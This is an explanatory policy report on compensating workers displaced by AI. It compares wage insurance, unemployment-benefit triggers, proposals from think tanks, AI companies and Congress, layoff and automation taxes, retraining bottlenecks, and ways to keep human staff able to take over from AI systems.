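The investigators wrongly approve only one in ten of the people AI did not displace, but there are so many of those people that the ones approved by mistake receive more than a third of the money. A stricter test would reduce that share but also turn away more of the people the programme was meant for.

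A list of eligible occupations avoids investigations, so payments can start quickly, but officials have to predict which jobs AI will take. The Argument's essay notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have prepared for the wrong problem. A list can also exclude some workers who lose their jobs in the same closure. If a call centre closes, its agents would qualify but its payroll clerk might not.

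Helping the other 800 is a mistake if the aim is to make those who gain from AI compensate those who lose, but not if the aim is to limit the harm of losing a job, because the travel company's telephone staff also have rent to pay.

The best argument for a narrow rule is cost. About 2.5 million American workers are displaced each year, and employers have blamed AI for about 60,000 layoffs a year. If a quarter of each group trained for two years on TAA's terms, at about $38,700 each, the programme would cost roughly $24 billion a year for all displaced workers and $0.6 billion for those whose layoffs were blamed on AI. A narrow programme can therefore offer each person much more.

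That saving has led several groups to propose copying TAA. During the Biden administration, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal to extend it to workers displaced by AI and robots. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* suggests an "AI Adjustment Assistance", though it also raises the option of opening TAA's benefits to everyone. But TAA cost little partly because it failed to reach people. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme missed many of the workers it was designed for, with serious economic and political consequences.

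A better way to limit spending is to base help on the size of the loss. About 1.1 million of the 2.5 million had been with their employer for at least three years, and long-serving workers tend to lose the most. Officials can check length of service and old pay in records they already hold. Wage insurance limits spending in a similar way, because an agent who finds an equally well-paid job receives nothing.

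None of these rules helps the graduate whom nobody hired. Unemployment insurance excludes her as well, because it depends on past earnings.

### What the plans of 2025 and 2026 offer

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has argued for wage insurance for about twenty years, and in October 2026 he published a plan for "transition insurance" with cost estimates. An earlier Brookings plan, *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), proposed paying permanently displaced full-time workers half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years, regardless of why they lost their jobs. It estimated the cost at $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. The annual total is nearly $6 billion in today's prices.

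The 2005 estimate still looks reasonable. The American scheme for older workers cost about $3,100 per eligible person, so covering the 1.1 million long-serving workers displaced each year would cost about $3.4 billion. The total would rise if more people knew about the scheme or if its payment limits were looser.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programmes together because nobody knows whether AI will cause a brief rise in unemployment or a lasting shortage of jobs. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, and the government could increase the payments if jobs became scarce. Paying $50 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $160 billion a year. The insurance would cost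 much less but would require the government to decide whose job AI had taken.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a fund that employees, freelancers and gig workers would all have to join. Benefits would vary with past earnings, the chance of finding work and the amount of retraining needed. This would fill a gap, since many freelancers have no unemployment insurance. But a freelance translator who gets fewer commissions has no layoff date, and her clients may not know whether they would have hired her if AI did not exist.

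Other groups would rather repair unemployment insurance for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina have cut the maximum benefit period from 26 weeks to 12, and that benefits in many states replace 30 percent of old wages or less, though the original goal was half. Someone who earned $1,000 a week would receive $13,000 over 26 weeks at half pay, but $3,600 over 12 weeks at 30 percent.

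The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026) recommends larger and longer benefits, common eligibility rules and better data for job-seekers. It also recommends changing employers' incentives, since American firms generally pay more tax when their former workers claim benefits. The institute warns that eligibility for a separate AI programme would be hard to define, and that the programme would lapse if Congress did not renew it, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a similar plan by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick to expand existing programmes for all workers.

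*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (Equitable Growth, November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Equitable Growth found in earlier work on unemployment insurance that complicated applications deter even people who qualify. Higher benefits would not help those people unless states also made claiming easier.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose who runs their insurance. A displaced worker could stay with the state or join a fund run by a union or another certified worker organisation, which would pay her benefits, help her find a job and arrange training. Employers, workers and the federal government would finance the funds, and the state would transfer enough to her fund to cover her benefits. One aim is to rebuild union membership, which has fallen from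 about a third of workers to a tenth.

Unions running the funds might know local employers better than a state office does, and the best retraining programmes depend on that knowledge. But a union would have a reason to steer people towards unionised jobs, even when other jobs suited them better. In polling by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

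The centrist think tank Third Way mixes the two approaches. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose a national minimum unemployment benefit and automatic increases when layoffs rise. They would also offer wage insurance to people over a certain age who take lower-paid work because of AI, but they do not specify the age or the size of the payments. Taxing investment income more like wages would raise about $40 billion a year, by their estimate, and taxing gains that now escape tax at death could raise more than $200 billion over a decade. This revenue would easily cover wage insurance on the scale of the Brookings plan, though a higher national unemployment benefit could use up much of it.

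| Plan | Who could claim | Needs proof of AI's role? |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings wage insurance (2005) | Displaced full-time workers who take lower-paid jobs | No |
| Marinescu | Workers displaced by AI, and everyone for the dividend | For the insurance only |
| AI Frontiers | Employees and freelancers displaced by AI | Yes |
| Economic Policy Institute | Anyone who qualifies for unemployment insurance, under wider rules | No |
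| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers covered by unemployment insurance | No |
| Horwitz and Moller | As for the Economic Policy Institute, plus wage insurance for older workers | For wage insurance only |

### Proposals from AI companies and bills in Congress

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, linked help to the national unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
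|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Savings accounts that people could spend on retraining, wage insurance, grants for employer-linked training, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, help for industries that AI hits hard, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Longer support that moves towards the same amount for everyone, new taxes, perhaps a universal basic income |

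At the middle level, new entrants who had searched for work without success could also receive payments, which would now include the graduate. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement at that point, if they applied to every firm. It is not ready to recommend specific policies for the highest level, and the threshold for that level is vague, because "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent American unemployment of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933.

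OpenAI suggested in April 2026 that unemployment benefits and wage insurance should rise automatically when measures of AI displacement pass preset levels, and fall as conditions improve, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that they would become politically possible only if AI caused enough disruption to scramble American political coalitions. Google has taken a more modest approach, endorsing eight bipartisan proposals, including one to collect data on AI's effects on jobs and another to encourage training in AI through tax credits, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

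Congress has also concentrated on data and training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, for example, would require large employers to report layoffs that they attribute to AI and positions they left unfilled because of it. The accuracy of its figures would depend on employers' answers, and GovAI doubts that anyone can attribute layoffs reliably. Any of the six bills that Congress has not passed by January 2027 will lapse. The same deadline applies to the bills to revive TAA and to the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which is closest to what the Economic Policy Institute wants.

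### Triggers that widen benefits

A trigger is a rule that increases help automatically when a statistic crosses a set level. The United States has had one since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of unemployment insurance in a state when both of these are true:

share of insured workers drawing regular benefits ≥ 5 percent

that share ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the past two years

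Anthropic's framework criticises this trigger for acting late and unevenly, and the first condition explains much of the unevenness. Suppose two states both have 10 percent unemployment. In one, half of the unemployed draw regular benefits, so the share of workers drawing them is about 5 percent and the extra weeks can begin. In the other, strict rules and a 12-week limit mean that only a fifth of the unemployed draw benefits. The share is then about 2 percent, so people get no extension even though their benefits run out sooner. States may adopt an alternative trigger based on total unemployment, but many have chosen not to.

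The second condition can end the extension while unemployment is still high. If the share drawing benefits has been 5 percent for two years, it must reach 6 percent for the extension to continue. People who have been out of work for a long time can lose the extra weeks because unemployment has stopped rising.

Basing the trigger on total unemployment in every state would remove the unevenness, but the unemployment rate can miss AI job losses. Suppose workers in exposed occupations make up a tenth of the labor force, and their unemployment rate rises to 14 percent while everyone else's stays at 4 percent. The national rate is then 5 percent, which looks ordinary.

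The unemployment rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work. If 620 of 1,000 adults are working or looking for work, and 4 percent of those 620 are unemployed, about 595 have jobs. If the 620 falls to 580 and unemployment rises to 6 percent, about 545 have jobs. Employment has fallen by 8 percent, but the unemployment rate is still well below Anthropic's 10 percent level. Anthropic also suggests watching participation, underemployment and wages, but has not set levels at which those measures would change the help on offer.

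Finer triggers need data that governments mostly lack. The monthly American household survey covers about 60,000 households, too few to follow one occupation in one state. Most states' payroll records show what each employer paid but not the worker's occupation. Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025) summarises a report that calls for faster and more detailed labour statistics. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on how firms adopt AI. Adding occupation to payroll records would probably be the most useful change, because it would also help researchers evaluate retraining.

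OpenAI's proposed trigger would still require someone to estimate how many jobs AI had ended. A rough national estimate need not deny any particular person help, so the problem is less serious than for individual claims. But companies and unions would lobby over the formula, whereas they have less room to argue about the unemployment rate.

Help should start quickly, even if that means it sometimes starts too soon. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession, so a trigger that waits for very high unemployment could miss most of them. A trigger that acts too soon does less harm, because few people use the extra weeks of benefits when few are out of work.

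### Slow, fast and lasting displacement

No government has tried any of these plans for AI, and California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* notes that very little is known about how well social insurance can handle this kind of job loss. Their designs suggest these strengths and weaknesses:

| Plan | Slow | Fast | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings wage insurance and Litan | Strong, because people can find work at lower pay | Weak until firms start hiring | Payments end before the loss does |
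| Marinescu | Covers the full range of needs, if workers can prove cause | Investigators could fall behind | The dividend can grow, at great expense |
| Economic Policy Institute and Equitable Growth | Helps during the job search, but not with lower pay afterwards | Strong if states fix their systems first | Needs much longer benefits |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Leaves time to set up the funds | Works only if the funds already exist | Payroll contributions shrink with employment |
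| Horwitz and Moller | Reaches older workers who can prove cause | Benefits rise automatically | Assumes that new jobs will appear |
| Anthropic | Wage insurance and training are available at once | Longer benefits, perhaps too late | Has options but no settled plan |
| OpenAI | May never reach its thresholds | Strong if the data are quick enough | Support must continue while the measures stay high |

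Gradual job loss would be easy to neglect. If AI removed a few jobs at a time from thousands of firms, unemployment might hardly rise and no trigger for extra help would be met, yet each displaced worker could still lose a fifth of her pay for years. She would need help that did not depend on a national emergency. This is a reason to favour wage insurance and a better basic unemployment benefit.

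If AI displaces workers quickly, states would have to process a surge in claims. New American claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million as the pandemic shutdowns began, and nearly every state's computer system crashed, according to Evermore. The supplement the White House added that August ran out of money on 5 September, before half of the states had started paying it. A programme that also had to investigate the cause of each job loss would be slower still. Evermore would repair unemployment insurance now and rebuild the Employment Service, the public job-finding agency, instead of sending large numbers of people on long courses. The WIA trial's good results for one-to-one help support rebuilding the Employment Service.

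Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that expanded safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. But the research Anthropic cites suggests that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during recessions. That evidence is less reassuring about generous benefits in a strong job market, where a worker who stops looking is more likely to miss a job. It supports lengthening benefits in bad times more than keeping them long all the time.

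If there were never enough jobs again, encouraging people to search for work would matter less, as Marinescu points out, and a permanent income guarantee would make more sense than insurance. Paying people in proportion to their old wages would also be harder to defend, because a former claims supervisor might receive twice as much as a former call-centre agent for ten years, though neither could find work. Anthropic would therefore make payments more equal as benefits lengthened.

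Cash alone would not be enough in the United States, where many workers get health insurance through their employer. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers this reliance on employer insurance the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment programme. Workers who keep their old employer's plan after a layoff usually have to pay the full premium, including the share their employer used to pay. For a family, the premium can be more than the monthly unemployment benefit.

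## Who should pay, and would it slow the safe adoption of AI?

The way a government pays for helping displaced workers can change how many workers need help. It could use general taxes such as income tax, a payroll levy on every employer, a layoff tax that rises with the number of workers an employer dismisses, or an automation tax on each task an employer hands to machines.

| Source of money | Decision it changes | Likely effect |
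|---|---|---|
| General taxes | None about a particular job | Firms go on ignoring the public cost of a layoff |
| Payroll levy on all employers | Whether to employ people | Each worker costs slightly more, so software looks slightly cheaper |
| Layoff tax | Whether to dismiss a worker | Firms avoid or postpone some layoffs, and may hire more cautiously |
| Automation tax | Whether to hand over a task | Firms automate less, even where nobody would lose a job |

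Employers send in the money for a payroll levy, but workers probably bear most of the cost. Duggan, Johnston and Guo (2022), in *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer*, report that past studies typically found that employees pay steady, market-wide payroll taxes through lower wages. If a tax varies from firm to firm, the firm pays the difference out of its profits. A general levy would therefore mostly move money from people with jobs to people without them, while a layoff tax would take more from the firms that lay people off.

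### What a layoff costs everyone else

Suppose the claims handler who earns $52,000 loses her job and spends six months looking for another. Unemployment benefits at half pay cost the state $13,000. At the tax rates in the American wage insurance study, the state also loses about $7,000 in tax on the $26,000 she would have earned. The layoff costs the public about $20,000, which the firm has no reason to consider.

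If software could do her work for those six months for $15,000, the firm would save $11,000 by dismissing her. But if her free time were worth $5,000 to her, society would be $10,000 worse off, because it would spend $15,000 replacing work she could have done. With a $20,000 layoff tax, the firm would keep her. If the software cost only $2,000, the firm would save $24,000 before the tax, so it would still dismiss her, and society would be $3,000 better off.

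Blanchard and Tirole (2006), in *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection*, work this out in general. In their basic model a firm hires a worker, learns how much she can produce, and dismisses her if her output is below:

wage + payroll tax − layoff tax

Society loses from the layoff unless her output is below the value of her time out of work. If benefits fully make up for her lost wage, the firm makes the right choice when:

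layoff tax = unemployment benefits + payroll tax

In the simplest case, the layoff tax pays for all the benefits, so the government needs no payroll tax, and firms would provide the insurance themselves as severance pay. If the government taxes payrolls for other purposes, the layoff tax has to be higher, which is why the handler's firm should pay $20,000 and not just the $13,000 in benefits.

Blanchard and Tirole argue that funding unemployment benefits through payroll taxes, as European countries did at the time, goes the "wrong way". A firm pays nothing extra when it dismisses a worker, and the tax raises the cost of every worker it keeps. Personal unemployment accounts have the same flaw, and so would training accounts funded by a payroll charge.

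A layoff tax also gives a firm a reason to retrain. Suppose a $10,000 course would prepare the handler for a vacancy in another department, but the firm could recruit a trained person for $4,000. Without the tax, the firm saves $6,000 by dismissing her and recruiting. With a $20,000 tax, it saves $14,000 by retraining her. Unlike a fixed charge, one that depends on the benefits she draws also gives the firm a reason to help her after she has left. If the firm is charged $500 for each week of benefits, advice or training that gets her a job eight weeks sooner cuts the charge by $4,000.

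The tax applies whatever the reason for the layoff, so nobody has to prove that AI caused it. But it wouldn't stop firms from replacing people where AI is much cheaper. If software does a $52,000 job for $20,000 a year, the firm recovers a $20,000 tax in less than eight months.

### Higher or lower than the benefits?

Blanchard and Tirole give reasons to set the layoff tax above or below the cost of the benefits. Losing a job hurts people in ways that benefits don't repair, which justifies a higher tax, with the surplus going to cut payroll taxes. But some firms can't afford to pay the full cost. If a firm runs out of money after paying for its first 50 layoffs, the next 50 cost it nothing, so a lower rate on all 100 works better than a full rate on the first 50. Blanchard and Tirole believe most layoffs happen at financially healthy firms, so they would consider lower rates for fragile groups,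 such as small firms, before a cut for everyone.

A high tax may also make firms wary of hiring people they might have to dismiss. If officials can identify those workers, a hiring subsidy deals with this better than a lower layoff tax. A lower tax makes sense if workers use the firm's fear of the tax to bargain for higher pay. Blanchard and Tirole suspect that losing a job harms workers a great deal and that this may justify a tax higher than the unemployment benefits, but they accept that their model is too simple to set a rate.

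Firms could avoid the tax by pressing people to resign or by agreeing with them to call a layoff a resignation. They could also stop hiring, which would protect current claims handlers at the expense of graduates looking for work. An AI start-up that never employed claims handlers would owe nothing, while a competing insurer would pay for each one it dismissed.

### How American states already charge for layoffs

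The United States has had a weak layoff tax since the 1930s. Under a method called experience rating, firms pay more for unemployment insurance if their former workers have claimed more benefits. According to the Niskanen Center's *Creating a more dynamic unemployment insurance system*, which argues for abolishing experience rating, Wisconsin partly copied the idea from workplace injury insurance, where firms with more accidents paid more.

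Most states use one of two formulas. Some divide the benefits a firm's former workers claimed over the past three to five years by its taxable payroll, so a layoff stops affecting the firm's rate after that period. Others keep a running account of all the taxes the firm has paid and all the benefits its former workers have drawn, so a large layoff can raise its rate for many years.

Both formulas stop at a top rate, which applies only to part of each worker's pay. Multiplying the two gives the most a firm can owe for each employee in a year. These are the figures for January 2026 in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026):

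| State | Pay taxed per worker | Top rate | Most a firm can owe per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $7,000 | 5.4% | $378 |
| California | $7,000 | 6.2% | $434 |
| Iowa | $20,400 | 5.4% | $1,102 |
| New York | $17,600 | 9.825% | $1,729 |
| Washington | $78,200 | 5.4% | $4,223 |
| North Dakota | $46,600 | 9.67% | $4,506 |

Federal law lets states tax as little as $7,000 of each worker's pay for unemployment insurance, a minimum unchanged since 1983 (EY, 2026). Iowa's maximum tax per worker was $3,555 in 2025, before the state cut both its top rate and the pay it taxes, according to EY's *Iowa law lowers SUI wage base and maximum SUI tax rate* (2026). New York instead raised the pay it taxes from $12,800.

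A firm already at the top rate pays nothing more right away for its next layoff. The firm is also charged only for the workers who remain, which is a serious weakness if AI replaces most of a workforce. Suppose a California insurer dismisses 80 of its 100 employees, and each draws the maximum benefit of $450 a week for 26 weeks. The benefits cost $936,000, but the state can charge the insurer at most $8,680 a year for its 20 remaining employees.

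Even a small tax penalty for layoffs seems to reduce job cuts somewhat. Duggan and colleagues studied up to 79 industries in 46 states from 2001 to 2019. They used each industry's employment in the rest of the country to measure changes in demand, then checked whether firms cut fewer jobs where layoffs cost more. A fall in demand that would have cut employment by 9 percent without any penalty cut it by about 8 percent with the average penalty. Under that average penalty, a firm with 100 workers that laid off ten paid about $8,900 more tax in the first year, or $890 for each person laid off.

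The same study found that the penalty did not reduce hiring in good times. But Duggan and colleagues also cite Johnston, who found that higher unemployment taxes reduced hiring in Florida, and Guo, who found that manufacturers were more likely to close plants in high-tax states during downturns. The penalty also gives firms a reason to discourage former workers from claiming benefits they are owed. A firm that expects business to recover may keep a worker to avoid an $890 charge, but that charge wouldn't stop it from adopting software that saves $32,000 a year.

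### Do dismissal costs slow new technology?

Many countries make dismissal expensive through notice periods, severance pay and court cases. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), a European Commission paper, used new survey data to compare firms across OECD countries. Where dismissal rules were stricter, fewer firms used AI and other technologies that require them to reorganise their workforce. The link was weaker for digital tools that firms can add without reorganising, and strongest among large, established firms.

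Earlier technologies show a similar pattern. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer industrial robots where dismissal rules were stricter. Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, found that risky industries, which contribute strongly to productivity growth, were smaller and had slower productivity growth in countries with stricter rules. Firms may have to dismiss staff if a risky technology fails, so costly dismissals make safer technologies more attractive. Bartelsman and his coauthors also argue, in VoxEU's *Employment protection and technological choices*, that computers raised the economic cost of strict rules by giving firms more options that were risky but valuable.

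These are comparisons between countries, which also differ in taxes, schooling and the size of their firms. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2021) argue that labour regulation can have the opposite effect in some jobs, because it can make low-skilled workers more expensive, so firms replace them with machines. Their results, based on dismissal rules, union membership and the coverage of union agreements, broadly support this. Together the studies suggest that strict rules slow the adoption of technologies that require a firm to reorganise, but may speed up the direct replacement of low-paid work.

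The cost of delaying AI adoption depends on how much AI adds to output. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European and American firms. To keep a firm's own circumstances from distorting the result, they used adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. For a worker who produces $60,000 a year, each year's delay would cost about $2,400. AI has improved a great deal since those firms adopted it, so the cost of delay is probably higher now.

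A layoff tax may have different effects from strict dismissal law because a firm knows the tax in advance, while a court case can take years and end unpredictably. Blanchard and Tirole would therefore use the tax to replace some of the courts' power to decide whether a layoff is justified. TUAC (2026), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, disputes the broader argument for weakening job protection.

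Job security could also speed up adoption, because workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to obstruct a new system or withhold what they know. There is little direct evidence for this, though some unions have accepted machines in exchange for security. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise cargo handling. The employers promised in return not to lay off fully registered dockers, and paid about $5 million a year towards guaranteed wages and early retirement. Less senior dockers got no such promise, and one agreement is not enough to tell how often the bargain would work with AI.

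### When more training places speed up automation

Spending on retraining can change how fast firms automate. Seyed Morteza Emadi, a professor at the University of North Carolina's business school, describes one way this can go wrong, which he calls the "capacity-adoption paradox" (UNC Kenan-Flagler, *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*, 2026). When workers leave a threatened job to retrain, the remaining workers become scarcer and their pay rises, which gives firms more reason to replace them.

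Suppose a city's insurers employ 300 claims handlers at $52,000 a year each, and software that could do one handler's job costs $54,000 a year. A college opens a new course with 100 places, and 100 handlers leave to take them. The insurers raise pay to $55,000 to keep the rest. Software is now cheaper than the remaining 200 handlers, so the insurers dismiss them, and the course has no places left for them.

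In Emadi's model this happens only when three conditions hold together:

- The displaced workers all need the same retraining.
- The technology is advanced enough that a small rise in labour costs speeds up its adoption.
- Too few people are left doing the work by hand.

If any of these is missing, extra training places help as intended. In the example, a second course would have let the 200 train for other work. If the software had cost $80,000, a $3,000 raise would not have changed the insurers' decision. The paradox also requires workers who can afford to quit and retrain before they lose their jobs, and few can. Emadi's argument rests on a model, so it is a reason to check for bottlenecks before expanding a course, not a reason to cut retraining.

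Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models the opposite problem, in which the number of training places stays fixed while automation speeds up. Workers finish retraining at a yearly rate of:

Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year, *U* is the number of displaced workers waiting or training, and *ρ* is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. Suppose *Z* is 100,000 and *ρ* is 1. With 50,000 people waiting or training, about 39,000, or 79 percent, would finish in a year. With 300,000, about 95,000, or 32 percent, would finish. Some of the people left waiting give up and leave the labour force.

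Levy Yeyati compares two paths that end with the same amount of automation. When the main part of the transition takes 14.6 years, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years. Speeding up makes society better off only if AI still has at least 7.2 percent to add to productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues measured a gain of 4 percent, but more capable AI could well exceed 7.2 percent.

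Each extra layoff also lengthens the queue for everyone else. In the model, a layoff at the busiest moment costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $67,000 at $52,000 a year. A layoff five years later costs them 0.46 years, or about $24,000, partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. These amounts depend on how quickly training can expand, which nobody has measured well for AI.

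Emadi suggests a levy, similar to a rush-hour congestion charge, on the companies whose AI rollouts put the most pressure on retraining. Within a single company, a central workforce office could stagger rollouts with quotas or approvals, without any payment.

A charge like this is better justified than a flat automation tax. The flat tax in the layoff-trap model was meant to correct lost sales, which may be small, and it would fall on every automated task, even in firms where no one loses a job. If AI adoption usually leaves employment unchanged, as in the European data, such a tax mostly discourages output without protecting anyone. The tax is also hard to define. When software reads a customer's letter, looks up the policy and drafts a reply for the handler to correct, officials would have to decide how many tasks it had automated.

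Layoffs are easier to count, so a government could turn Emadi's levy into a higher layoff tax in any occupation and region where training programs are full. But training queues are also long in recessions, when firms are least able to pay. A fair version would need to exempt struggling firms or let them pay later.

### Keeping people able to take over from AI

Safe adoption means using AI while people keep the skill and authority to check it, correct it and take over from it. A firm can fail at this without dismissing anyone, because people lose skills they don't use. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a study of experienced doctors who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found a growth that could turn cancerous in 28.4 percent of examinations. When they later worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent.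 The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much of the work to pass through a worker and how much to leave to AI. The worker is less productive than the AI when it works, so involving her lowers output now. But when the AI fails, she has to do the job alone. Her skill changes like this from one period to the next:

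new skill = old skill + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (AI's level − old skill)

In this formula *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *h* is how involved she is, from 0 to 1, *φ* is how fast she learns and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. Her skill stays the same when:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With the values from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, the result is:

| Chance that the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep her skill |
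|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 98% |

As AI becomes more reliable, a worker gets less practice working without it, so she has to take part in more of the ordinary work to stay ready. But the firm also needs her less often, and if workers can't leave, a firm in this model involves her less. It involves its least skilled workers most, because they gain the most skill for the least extra pay, and lets its best workers' skills decline. In the last period it involves nobody who is less productive than the AI. By the same logic, an insurer that plans to close its claims department next year has little reason to maintain its handlers' skills now.

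Workers' ability to leave changes this in two ways. Workers prefer jobs that build skills other employers value, so if firms all pay about the same, they can attract people by giving them more real work. They do this most for skilled workers close to the AI's level. But if workers respond only weakly to such offers, each firm invests less than it would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit. In one example with two otherwise identical firms, the first keeps its workers fully involved, while the second leaves everything to AI and later hires from the same pool. The second earns about 4 percent more per worker. This is Pigou's poaching problem, except that workers build their skills through practice on the job instead of a training course.

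Singh and colleagues have no data on how firms behave. Their model covers only two periods and includes only the revenue a firm loses when AI fails. If faulty software denies valid insurance claims or misses a tumour, customers and patients bear much of the harm. A firm will therefore tend to keep too little human skill in reserve even when nobody poaches its staff, unless courts or regulators make it pay for those mistakes. Singh and colleagues also assume that everyone can see when the AI has failed, but in practice noticing a failure takes skill too.

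### Which delays prevent harm?

Suppose new claims software would save an insurer $100,000 a month but has a 2 percent chance each month of a serious fault. The fault would cost customers $10 million in wrongly denied claims if nobody on staff could take over, or $1 million if a trained team could step in. The team costs $30,000 a month and needs three months to prepare.

The team cuts the expected harm from $200,000 a month, which is twice the saving, to $20,000, making the rollout worth $50,000 a month after paying the team. Waiting three months for the team leaves society $300,000 better off than starting at once without it. If the chance of a fault were 0.1 percent, the expected harm without a team would be only $10,000 a month. Waiting would then lose $270,000, and the team would not be worth its cost.

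A layoff tax would delay both rollouts by the same amount, and it might not prevent the harm even in the first case. The insurer could avoid the tax by keeping its handlers and moving them to other work, where they would forget how to judge a claim. An automation tax would also affect both rollouts, since it makes software that files address changes more expensive along with software that denies claims.

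Rules about readiness would fit the problem better. Where AI mistakes can seriously hurt other people, a regulator could require a firm to show that its staff can still do the work without AI before it expands the system, and to retest them periodically. Singh and colleagues describe methods that could support this, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before using AI, or to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Workers who have just lost claims jobs elsewhere would be good candidates for the reserve team, but only if firms hire them before their skills fade.
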